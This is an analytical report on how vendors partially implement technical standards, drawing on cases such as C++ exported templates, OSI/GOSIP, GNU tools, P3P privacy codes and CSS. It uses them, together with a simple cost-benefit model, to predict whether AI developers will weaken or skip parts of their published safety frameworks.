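# Partial implementation of standards, and what it predicts for AI safety frameworks

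## The observation about vendors and the frameworks it is applied to

Companies that build products to a technical standard often implement only part of it. According to Wikipedia's article on profiles in engineering, vendors can ignore features they view as unimportant, "yet prevail in the long run". Their version may then become the standard in practice, whatever the official document requires. Something similar could happen to AI developers' safety frameworks, the published documents in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A developer could keep the easy parts, drop the burdensome ones and still sell its models, setting a weaker norm for everyone else.

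The Wikipedia sentence is not evidence that this will happen, or even that it happens much in engineering. It has no citation and names no vendor, and the article's only reference is to a help page for road-design software, which uses "profile" in a different sense. Because the sentence uses "can", a single case would make it true. It also doesn't show how many vendors skipped the same parts of a standard and lost, so the argument has to rest on actual cases.

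### Standards and profiles

A standard is a published specification for several organisations to follow. It usually contains both mandatory requirements and optional features, and conformance means meeting every mandatory requirement. For example, a standard for electric plugs might require a fuse and allow an indicator light. A manufacturer who leaves out the light would still conform, but one who leaves out the fuse would not, even though appliances would work just as well and the customer may never find out.

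A profile is a chosen subset of a standard's features and options. Some profiles are declared. The British and American governments, for instance, each published one called GOSIP for OSI, a large family of networking standards. Declaring the choice is useful because two products built from the same specification may not work together if their makers picked different options. An implementer can go further and publish a conformance statement, which lists each requirement and whether it has been met. Other profiles are undeclared. The vendor ships the subset without saying so, as with the plug sold without a fuse, and buyers have to discover the gaps themselves.

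A de facto standard is the version that most people follow in practice, even if it differs from the official text. If plugs without fuses outsold plugs with them, and appliance makers began to design for them, fuseless plugs would be the de facto standard even if the official one still required a fuse. Standards bodies sometimes make a de facto standard official later. Adobe's PDF format, for example, spread through free reader software long before it became an international standard in 2008.

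### Where safety frameworks came from

The idea of a safety framework came in 2023 from METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR called it a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, a week before METR publicly explained the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as one the company was adopting unilaterally. It singled out a commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its models' abilities outran its safety procedures.

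A good policy, according to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), has five components:

- limits, meaning the observed abilities that would make further scaling unsafe;
- protections, meaning the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain the risk;
- evaluation, meaning the tests that would catch early warning signs;
- response, meaning a readiness to pause if protections cannot keep up;
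- accountability, meaning ways for others to check that all this happens and that the policy does not change in a rushed or opaque way.

Most later frameworks express the limits as capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. METR gave the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would need security good enough to stop thieves taking the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) before it was safe to build the model. Before releasing it, the developer would also need monitoring and restrictions on use.

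METR hoped that third parties would compare and criticise the policies, that the policies would improve, and that the experience would feed into regulation, which is roughly the opposite of what the observation about vendors would predict. It thought outsiders would probably ask for higher standards than developers had set themselves. But METR also expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", and it recognised that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested an exception under which a developer might, in some scenarios, continue scaling if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high, had exhausted other remedies, and told its employees, its board and state authorities that continuing was no longer safe. This exception resembles the later competitor clause, which lets a developer relax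 a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government presented as a world first. In the full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Each also undertook to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

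The text sets no thresholds. Each company chooses its own, preferably with input from its home government, and may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, so long as they publish their reasons. One sentence at the end is in tension with this flexibility: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

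In February 2025 an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) brought the number of signatories to twenty. The news service MLex (2025) reported that the newcomers were Nvidia, the coding-model company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to that month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled within the year.

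The other eight signatories had done less. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running index, listed no framework for six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

The total had not changed by September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies using evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had neither signed at Seoul nor published a framework.

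In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This second shared text is also voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. All six signatories already had frameworks, so it did not increase the number of companies that have one.

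### Who writes the text

The comparison with vendors has one large flaw. A plug manufacturer works from a standard that other people wrote and that it cannot change alone, while an AI developer writes its own detailed framework under a loose shared commitment, interprets it and revises it when it likes. Partial adoption can therefore happen in two ways: the developer can leave parts of the shared commitment out of its framework, or it can fail to follow parts of the framework it wrote.

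Partial implementation can occur in the drafting, when a developer writes a narrow framework, one whose text leaves out something the shared commitments call for. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed at Seoul, is an example. According to METR's comparison, it has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development. The missing capability thresholds do not by themselves make the framework narrow, since the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds. The missing halting conditions are harder to excuse, because the Seoul signatories explicitly promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

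Partial implementation can also take the form of an unmet commitment, which is something a developer promises in its own framework and does not do. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, made such an accusation in September 2026. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so. This is a critic's allegation, and it is useful here mainly as an example of how a critic compares a promise with a record of conduct and points to the gap.

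Anyone can find a narrow framework in an afternoon, because both texts are public. An unmet commitment is harder to find, because doing so requires knowing what the company did, and much of that is not public.

Unlike a plug manufacturer, a developer can also delete an inconvenient promise before breaking it, which leaves a narrower framework instead of an unmet commitment. Revisions are frequent. METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. Revisions also tend to loosen the frameworks. Zhu traced each commitment through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section.

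That 75 per cent figure is less damning than it sounds, because it leaves out 173 entirely new commitments and gives a trivial loosening the same weight as a serious one. AI models also did much of the coding, and no second human coder checked the author's judgments. Still, the figure is good evidence that the frameworks' text changes. Checking whether a developer follows its framework is therefore an incomplete test, since a company could pass every year while steadily weakening its commitments.

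### The prediction in four steps

The Wikipedia sentence is about how a vendor fares, so applying it to AI safety norms means extending it. A weaker norm would result only if a developer survived its omissions and those omissions spread to other developers. The full prediction has four steps, and any of them could fail.

1. **Developers leave out the costly parts.** This fails if they keep the expensive commitments, or if the ones they drop were doing little anyway. There is some early support for it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors might do. A pause is about the most expensive thing a framework can demand. But a company might also drop such a pledge because it had come to think that pausing alone would not make anyone safer, and the change of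 text would look the same.

2. **Nobody can establish the omission.** An omission is detectable when outsiders can see the conduct and the wording settles that it is a breach. Both conditions have to hold. A precise promise about secret tests fails on visibility. A promise to take "appropriate" measures fails on wording, even if the company does everything in public. The wording is the more doubtful part of the whole prediction, since each developer chooses how tightly to bind itself.

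3. **The developer loses nothing in the market.** A vendor that drops a feature its customers need will hear about it, because the product stops working with other products. A model works the same on Monday morning whether or not its developer carried out a promised risk assessment. Any penalty has to come from people who read frameworks and care. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer complained that almost nobody did: people distinguished companies that had safety plans from companies that did not, and paid little attention to the contents. If that is right, a thin framework earns nearly as much credit as a thick one. It is one person's impression, though, from before most of the twelve frameworks existed.

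4. **Rivals and rule-makers settle on the reduced version.** One company's thin framework is only that company's framework. It becomes a de facto standard when competitors cut theirs to match, or when legislators and standards bodies take existing practice as their measure of what is reasonable. This fails if some rivals stay stricter, or if a law sets a floor above what the laxest developer does. It would also fail if METR's original hope came true and comparison between frameworks pushed them upward.

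A chain like this is less likely to hold than it sounds when told as a story. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 41 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the steps do not matter equally. For example, the prediction could still come true if an omission were exposed. In engineering, buyers can often test a product and see what the vendor skipped, and some vendors may win anyway. Similarly, an AI developer whose omission became public could still set the norm if customers stayed and no authority acted.

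## When vendors left out parts of a technical standard, and who won

For more than a decade, almost every company that sold a C++ compiler left out one mandatory feature, and the standards committee then removed it from the standard. This is one of the clearest engineering examples of vendors ignoring part of a standard and prevailing. Other cases are less clear-cut, and the least clear-cut is the one most like an AI safety framework, a privacy standard for websites.

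### Exported templates in C++

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a program that a computer can run. C++ programmers heavily use templates, which are pieces of code that work for many types of data, such as a sorting routine that handles both numbers and names. The compiler ordinarily needs a template's full source wherever a program uses the template. The 1998 C++ standard also required compilers to support "export", a feature meant to let programmers keep that source in a separate file.

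The committee had voted to include export over the objections of Edison Design Group (EDG), a company that licenses compiler components to other vendors. EDG implemented it anyway to conform to the standard. *Why We Can't Afford Export* (Sutter and Plum, 2003) reported that EDG took a year and a half to reach a workable design, then needed three person-years to develop it. The same team had written a complete implementation of Java in two person-years. When other compiler writers asked EDG how best to implement export, EDG advised them not to.

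By March 2003 only one commercial compiler, Comeau, supported export, a C++ template feature. Intel had built its own compiler on EDG's code, which included export, but shipped it with export switched off. Few programmers had heard of the feature. Most of those who had heard of it expected it to hide their source code or speed up compilation, and it did neither. John Spicer of EDG pointed out that a programmer could trivially rearrange any program that used export to work without it.

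Sutter and Plum wanted the committee to drop the requirement. They warned that vendors would otherwise either spend a year or two implementing export instead of doing more useful work, or keep ignoring it and damage the standard's credibility. Sutter had an interest in the outcome because he worked for Microsoft, whose compiler lacked export. But the figures on implementation effort came from EDG, which had the most to lose if the committee removed the feature.

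Six years later, the British delegation raised the matter again in WG21's *Deprecation of export* (2009), an entry in the committee's list of open issues. It called exported templates "a great idea that is generally understood to have failed" and suggested deprecating them, which means marking them for possible removal later. EDG asked for removal instead. As Sutter (2010) explained in *Trip Report March 2010 ISO C++ Standards Meeting*, a deprecated feature remains part of the standard, so vendors would still have had to support it in order to conform. In March 2010 the committee voted to remove export. ISO's *Annex C (informative) Compatibility*, which lists the changes from the previous edition, gives the reason as "No implementation consensus", so the vendors' refusal to build the feature was enough to have it dropped.

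Nobody had hidden anything. A program that used export simply failed to compile on nearly every product, and programmers responded by not using export.

### OSI and the American government's profile

The OSI networking standards had far more official support than export did, and they lost too. By the mid-1980s, large computer companies and governments on several continents had committed themselves to OSI. Its designers could not agree on which of two ways of moving data across a network to use, so they included both as options. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of the project, this made the standards bigger and more complex. Meanwhile TCP/IP, the rival set of protocols that the internet still runs on, was spreading among researchers.

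From 15 August 1990, American federal agencies had to specify the protocols in GOSIP, the government's profile of OSI, when they bought networking products. NIST's revised *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) let an agency waive this rule only if compliance would harm its mission or cost it a great deal of money. The agency then had to explain the decision in writing and notify two committees of Congress. An agency that merely wanted TCP/IP didn't need a waiver, because the same document let agencies buy other products in addition to the GOSIP ones "for the indefinite future", and its mandate covered only what they bought, not what they ran.

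Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, a discussion on an internet history mailing list, quoted an account in which many network administrators kept running TCP/IP networks for exactly this reason. A participant who signed as Andy (2022) was sure that one compliance plan "just went on a shelf somewhere" after it had met the requirement to have a plan. Nowicki (2022), who had been the only TCP/IP engineer at Sun Microsystems while a whole team worked on OSI, recalled that even the Corporation for Open Systems, a group formed to promote OSI, used TCP/IP internally. These are memories from three decades later, and Nowicki had worked on the protocol that won, but they fit the official documents well.

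OSI also had practical problems. A month after the mandate took effect, Tech Monitor reported NIST's warning that the first conformance tests might be incomplete or flawed, so buyers had no guarantee that a product fully complied. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, a refereed paper by a long-time participant in computing standards, blames severe connection problems on a lack of test suites and reference implementations (working examples that vendors can use to interpret the text). Companies also had to buy the OSI standards from the publisher on paper, one copy at a time, while anyone could implement the internet protocols for free.

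In May 1994 a panel that NIST had set up concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, sent the resulting proposal to other network engineers and urged them to write in support, since "special interests" would surely write against it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) ended the requirement to specify GOSIP and let agencies choose internet standards instead. A year later Route Fifty's *Out of step* (1996) complained that the government had accepted TCP/IP "long after the market at large had made its choice".

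Sun and other vendors did build the OSI software, so this isn't strictly a case of vendors leaving things out. The customers obeyed the purchasing rule but ignored its purpose. The nearest equivalent among AI developers would be a company that met its Seoul commitment by publishing a safety framework but didn't use the framework to make its decisions.

### GNU and POSIX

The GNU Project, which writes free versions of the usual Unix tools, openly disregards parts of standards on principle, including parts of POSIX, which specifies how Unix-like operating systems should behave. POSIX requires df, which reports free disk space, and du, which reports how much space files take up, to count in units of 512 bytes by default. GNU's versions default to kilobytes, so for a file that occupies ten kilobytes, a conforming du prints 20 and GNU's prints 10.

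The GNU Project's *Non-GNU Standards* calls outside standards "suggestions, not orders" and says the POSIX rule that disk tools report sizes in 512-byte units is ridiculous. Users can turn on the official behaviour with a setting called POSIXLY_CORRECT, originally named POSIX_ME_HARDER. GCC, the project's compiler, has a similar switch for C. The C standard prohibits nearly all extensions, but GCC includes many, and some later became part of the standard.

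GNU has a declared profile that gives reasons for its departures and lets users switch back to conformance. Its developers follow most of POSIX and nearly all of the C standard, because otherwise people's scripts and programs would stop working and those people would complain. Where GNU does depart from the text, the claim that users are better off rests only on GNU's own judgment. Still, most Linux systems come with GNU's tools, and many of their users take it for granted that df counts in kilobytes.

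### P3P, a standard about conduct

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) is the best engineering precedent for safety frameworks because it was a standard for describing something outsiders mostly can't see, namely what an organisation does with people's data. With a compiler or a disk tool, anyone who has a copy can check what it does. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published P3P in 2002 as part of an attempt by the industry to regulate itself. A website would state its privacy practices in a form that software could read, and the visitor's browser would compare them with the visitor's preferences.

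A full policy was a detailed file, while a compact policy was a string of three- and four-letter codes about cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in a browser to recognise it later. For example, CUR meant that the site used the data to provide the service the visitor had asked for, TEL meant that it used the data for telemarketing, and IND meant that it might keep the data indefinitely.

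Compact policies were optional, but a site that used one had to publish a full policy as well and make its compact statements in good faith. Unless it declared that it collected nothing that could identify anyone, it also had to include at least one code for each of five matters: the purpose of collection, the recipients, how long it kept the data, the kinds of data, and people's access to their own records. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding.

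Microsoft gave websites a strong reason to take part. Many pages include content from other companies, such as advertisers. By default, Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 rejected those companies' cookies if they came without a compact policy, or with one disclosing that the company collected identifiable data without giving people a choice. But the browser looked only for combinations of codes that it counted as unsatisfactory. It ignored codes that didn't exist and never checked whether the required ones were there. A company could therefore have its cookies rejected for honestly describing an intrusive practice, but get them accepted by sending one meaningless word.

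*Token Attempt*, a 2010 Carnegie Mellon University study by Leon, Cranor and colleagues, examined how many sites were doing something like this. The researchers collected 55,636 web addresses from the stored results of a privacy search engine, the members of the TRUSTe privacy certification scheme, the 100 most-visited websites, and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 their software visited every address and found compact policies at 33,139 of them. The researchers wrote scripts to catch faults visible in the codes themselves, because comparing each policy with the company's real practices would have taken far too long. The scripts looked for three faults: codes that did not exist, missing required codes, and codes that contradicted each other. The software also looked for the compulsory full policy.

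| What the scripts found | Sites | Share of all sites | Of these, share with a full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 21,963 | 66% | 27% |
| At least one error | 11,176 | 34% | 10% |
| Required codes missing | 6,402 | 19% | 7% |
| Codes that do not exist | 3,839 | 12% | 7% |
| Site analyses individuals but lists no data that identifies them | 3,977 | 12% | 15% |
| Site contacts people but lists no contact details | 3,899 | 12% | 8% |

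Some policies had several faults, so the rows overlap. Of the sites with a compact policy, 79 per cent had no full policy, which broke the standard whichever codes they used. Internet Explorer would have accepted cookies from 99 per cent of the sites, including 98 per cent of those with errors.

Some errors were plainly slips, such as OPT for OTP, but others are hard to explain that way. Amazon's compact policy consisted of the code AMZN, which means nothing in P3P. Facebook's was the single word HONK when the researchers looked in 2009, and later contained two real codes, neither of which describes any collection or use of data.

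Many site owners had copied their policies from advice pages. Microsoft's support site suggested the string "CAO PSA OUR" to people whose cookies Internet Explorer was blocking by mistake. The string lacks two of the required kinds of code, and the researchers found it 2,756 times, a quarter of all the faulty policies. A blog published by O'Reilly recommended a different string that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and the researchers found that one 4,360 times. Its syntax is valid, so the scripts did not flag it. The researchers looked into 30 of the sites that used it. They could find no privacy policy in ordinary language for half of them, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the codes.

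The 34 per cent figure therefore understates how many policies were inaccurate. If every site with the O'Reilly string was misdescribing itself, the share would be about 47 per cent. The figure also overstates how many organisations misbehaved, because six domains that host large numbers of sites produced nearly 40 per cent of the faulty policies. Counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 24 per cent. The sample wasn't random. Cranor had also sat on the steering group that worked out P3P's specifications, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010), so she was not a neutral observer. But the scripts applied fixed rules to public data, which leaves little room for bias in the counts.

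Motive is harder to establish. Leon and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the cookie filter and did not consider whether their codes were accurate. The last column of the table partly supports this conclusion, because sites with missing or invented codes rarely had the full policy. A site that had tried to follow the standard and made a mistake would probably have written one.

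Outside checks did little to prevent errors in P3P policies. Of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites that had compact policies, 134 had errors in them, about the same rate as other sites, which suggests that TRUSTe was not checking them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had pursued companies over deceptive privacy policies written in ordinary language, but by 2010 it had not brought a case over a machine-readable one. Critics had already complained that P3P lacked enforcement provisions. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2008) recorded the complaint in *P3P deployment* and replied that a P3P policy was as legally valid as one in plain language, which may have been true but made no difference while nobody sued.

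Digiday described P3P support in Internet Explorer and Mozilla as rudimentary and found no widespread use beyond that, which left websites with little reason to adopt it. W3C never relaxed the rule about full policies, but most sites with a compact policy didn't follow it, and in practice the standard became whatever Internet Explorer accepted.

Leon and colleagues thought that errors would fall if the browser checked for them, since companies would then have to correct their codes to keep their cookies. They also saw that companies might switch to misstatements that software can't detect, such as the O'Reilly string already in use.

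### CSS, where page authors could see the gaps

For years, browsers only partly supported CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, but these omissions did not last as well as others. Page authors who used an unsupported rule could see the layout break. In April 2005 the Web Standards Project, a campaign group of web developers, published a test page called Acid2 that turned such failures into a public contest. The page showed a smiling face in browsers that followed the rules it tested and a jumble in the rest. Safari passed that year, but Internet Explorer, which had most of the market, did not pass until version 8 in 2009.

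The fault lasted four years even though anyone could see it by opening a web page. Part of the reason, according to *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, is that website designers learn which features the main browsers share and build with those. A feature missing from the biggest browser can therefore go unused even when everyone knows about the gap. W3C also gave some ground when it revised the standard as CSS 2.1, dropping several features that browser makers had never implemented. But browsers could not leave out features that designers wanted and rivals already offered.

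Vendors also left some gaps by accident. In a W3C mailing list debate about whether browsers could be trusted to report which features they supported, one participant assumed that vendors would lie. Hickson (2005), who wrote the Acid2 test, replied that browsers did make false claims but that "it's completely unintentional". He knew of many features that vendors had believed sound for years until someone, usually Hickson himself, tested them and found them nearly unusable.

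### Omission, error and ambiguity

A missing feature looks the same to a user whether the vendor rejected it, implemented it badly or misread the text. *Difficulties implementing standards* (Egyedi and Dahanayake, 2003) classifies the reasons implementations of a standard diverge, based on OSI and two other families of standards. Several causes are in the standard itself: errors, ambiguities, inconsistencies, and parallel options that let two vendors choose differently. Others lie with the implementer, whose product may deviate functionally from the specification. This last group includes both deliberate omissions and Hickson's bugs.

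The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better testing would have fixed many of the CSS bugs, but it would not have led Intel to switch on export or GNU to count in 512-byte units, since both knew what the standard required. OSI's two competing designs were a drafting problem, since products could conform and still be incompatible. Egyedi's later *Standard-compliant, but incompatible?!* (2007) traces many failures of this kind to the way committees develop standards.

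Ambiguity also helps a vendor that wants to leave something out, because the vendor can do what is convenient and still claim to conform. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* points out that 19 inches is "pretty hard to miss" when a company builds equipment for a 19-inch rack, but software standards nearly always leave some behaviour poorly defined or undefined. Even for export, the standard left several questions open. EDG had to answer them alone, so a second vendor might have built a different version with an equal claim to be correct.

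A vendor that leaves out part of a standard may only be postponing it. Chappell, a software analyst, argues that companies like Microsoft go their own way because they don't want to wait for a standard to settle, and that they can comply later if the standard succeeds. Someone who inspected the product in the meantime could not tell whether the company meant to close the gap.

### When leaving something out worked

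The omissions that lasted were mostly of things that few people missed. Sutter and Plum knew of no production code that used export, and TCP/IP already did the job OSI was meant to do. P3P fits this pattern less well. People who relied on their browser's privacy setting needed accurate policies, but they had no way of knowing that they weren't getting them, so the omission lasted anyway.

Vendors also got away with omissions more easily when nothing visibly broke. Incomplete CSS support broke the page, and page authors could blame the browser vendor. P3P gave websites a reason to misstate their privacy policies, because an honest policy could break a site while a false one kept it working. Safety frameworks are closer to P3P, since customers would not notice a skipped evaluation.

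Market share mattered less consistently than the Wikipedia sentence about vendors prevailing might suggest. Internet Explorer's dominance decided the outcome for P3P, because nobody else made the checks it omitted. No single company was responsible for the failure of `export`, but so many vendors skipped it that programmers had almost no alternative, which gave the group the power that one dominant vendor would have had. The federal agencies that stayed with TCP/IP were customers rather than vendors.

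The authorities eventually gave way, but usually after the outcome was settled. The C++ committee removed export after vendors had ignored it for a decade, and NIST dropped the GOSIP mandate after TCP/IP had won. These decisions made the omissions officially acceptable but didn't cause them to succeed. An omission can also succeed without any formal change. With P3P, W3C kept its rule and regulators still considered the policies binding, but sites kept breaking the rule because nobody enforced it.

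Some of these omissions were improvements. C++ is probably better without export, which took a lot of effort to implement, did little, and would have kept compiler writers from more useful work. Federal agencies were better off with networks that connected to everyone else's. Someone counting only departures from the text would have recorded both as failures of compliance. The invalid P3P policies were not improvements, because the whole point of the standard was to give an accurate account of what a site did with people's data.

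These cases are also famous, and were chosen because their outcomes are known. In four of the five, the vendors that left out part of the standard prevailed. The cases show that this can happen, but not how often, because a company that skips a requirement and then loses its customers seldom leaves behind a committee paper explaining why. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need to follow many firms under the same voluntary standard, including those that gained nothing by skipping requirements, as they have done with environmental and chemical-industry programmes.

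## Which parts a developer has reason to leave out

Vendors left exported templates out of their C++ compilers because the feature took years to build and hardly any customers wanted it. An AI developer can weigh each part of a safety framework in the same way, although the people a safeguard protects are often not the developer's customers. This report's own simple model, given below, shows which parts are most at risk of being left out. Nobody has tested it on AI companies, but studies of voluntary programmes in other industries give some idea of whether its logic holds.

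### The model and a worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to carry out one part of a framework. Doing so costs c and brings a private benefit b, which is whatever the developer would gain even if no outsider ever checked. Leaving the part out risks a loss L, such as lost customers or a fine. The developer suffers that loss only if the omission is detectable. Call the chance that outsiders see it q, and the chance that the wording then settles that it is a breach s. The expected loss is q·s·L, and a self-interested developer adopts the part when

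b + q·s·L ≥ c.

The table applies this rule to three parts of an imaginary framework, using invented figures in millions of dollars.

| Part | c | b | q | s | L | b + q·s·L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report on each new model | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Adopted |
| Securing model weights against states | 200 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 300 | 75 | Left out |
| Safeguards on internal use, tight wording | 30 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 60 | 48.2 | Adopted |
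| Safeguards on internal use, loose wording | 30 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 60 | 19.4 | Left out |

The model report has no direct benefit for the developer, but it is cheap and everyone would notice if it were missing. Security against foreign intelligence agencies does benefit the developer, since the same measures keep out rivals. But outsiders can't inspect the company's servers, so a possible loss of 300 million from omitting the security becomes an expected loss of 15 million, and the developer has reason to leave it out. Better wording would not change that decision, because the right-hand total would reach only 90 million even with s at 1. With the current wording, the developer would pay for the security only if outsiders had at least about a 93 per cent chance of seeing the omission.

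The developer would probably still give its weights some protection. Suppose spending 40 of the 200 million would stop ordinary thieves and bring 50 of the 60 million in private benefit. The developer would buy that much protection for its own reasons and stop there. An outsider would see a real security programme and might have trouble telling that it fell short of what the developer had promised.

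Safeguards on internal use restrict what a company's own staff and AI agents can do with a model before its release. Whether a developer has reason to leave these safeguards out depends only on their wording. A rule that two senior officers must approve each internal use in writing might have an s of 0.9, while a promise of "appropriate oversight" might have 0.3. The developer is indifferent when s equals (c − b)/(q·L), which is 25/48, or about 0.52.

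### When the developer also writes the rule

An AI developer drafts its own framework, so it also chooses s. With the tight wording in the example, its best course is to adopt the internal safeguards at a net cost of 25 million. With the loose wording, its best course is to skip them and accept an expected loss of 14.4 million, which saves it 10.6 million. If the promise were so vague that nobody could establish a breach, skipping the safeguards would cost nothing.

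Taken literally, the model implies that a self-interested developer would write the vaguest possible promise wherever a safeguard costs more than it brings in. Real frameworks do contain some precise promises, so some other incentive must favour precision. Vague wording might damage the developer's credibility with customers, staff or officials. In the example, that damage would have to exceed 25 million for the developer to do better by making and keeping a precise promise than by making an empty one.

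The same rule applies to narrow frameworks. Both texts are public, so q is close to 1 and the result depends on s for the Seoul text. That text is vague about thresholds but fairly clear about when to halt.

### Effort moves to the measured tasks

The model treats each part separately, but in practice the parts compete for the same people's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech. Some might even cheat, as a South Carolina teacher had done by giving her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

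In their mathematics, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's own costs, is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and the ratio is 0.5, extra measured effort is worth only 2.5 after allowing for what it displaces. If the ratio is 0.8, the result is −2 and a bonus does harm. The full formula also divides by a term that grows with the worker's dislike of risk and the unreliability of the measure.

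Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a remodelling contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works. If the job is worthless without care, the owner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's attention to speed. This result depends on their assumption that people will do some work, up to a limit, without any incentive.

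For AI developers, outside praise and criticism can act as the bonus. If critics reward published documents, a safety team may spend its time writing them and run fewer tests. Published ratings of AI companies could have this effect. Making one omission easier to detect could therefore reduce the effort a company puts into a safeguard that nobody can see, a possibility the simple model leaves out.

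The comparison is loose, because outsiders don't employ the developer and a rich company can hire another team instead of reassigning people. The paper's evidence is also about pay. Electronics firms, for instance, tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much effort would move inside an AI company.

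### Policies detached from practice

A company can also adopt a policy for the sake of having one. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations take on departments, programmes and rules because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation that lacks them looks negligent. Following them closely may get in the way of the work, so organisations let their daily activity differ from the formal policy, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Their example closest to a safety framework is a No Smoking sign, which a building's owner needs to avoid charges of negligence even if no one enforces it.

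They described several ways organisations keep the gap from causing trouble. One is to make goals ambiguous, so that hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Organisations also avoid collecting data on results, and they minimise inspection or turn it into a ceremony. In the adoption model, ambiguous goals lower s and a lack of inspection lowers q. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to check them.

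Decoupling also explains why b should not include the credit a developer gets for publishing a framework. The developer keeps that credit whether or not it later carries out the tests, at least until somebody reveals that it skipped them, so the credit gives it a reason to promise the tests but not to carry them out.

None of this requires cynicism. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in such organisations mostly acted in good faith, and often worked informally to get good results even when the official procedure didn't help. They took no position on whether decoupling was bad for society overall. Their paper is a set of propositions with suggestions for research, so support for it has to come from later studies.

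### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry is a good test because its companies made general promises and set their own targets, and the law also required them to report their pollution. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

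*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members had become cleaner. It noted that the codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, nobody outside had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short. One of its board members called this approach "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the model, s and L would both be small.

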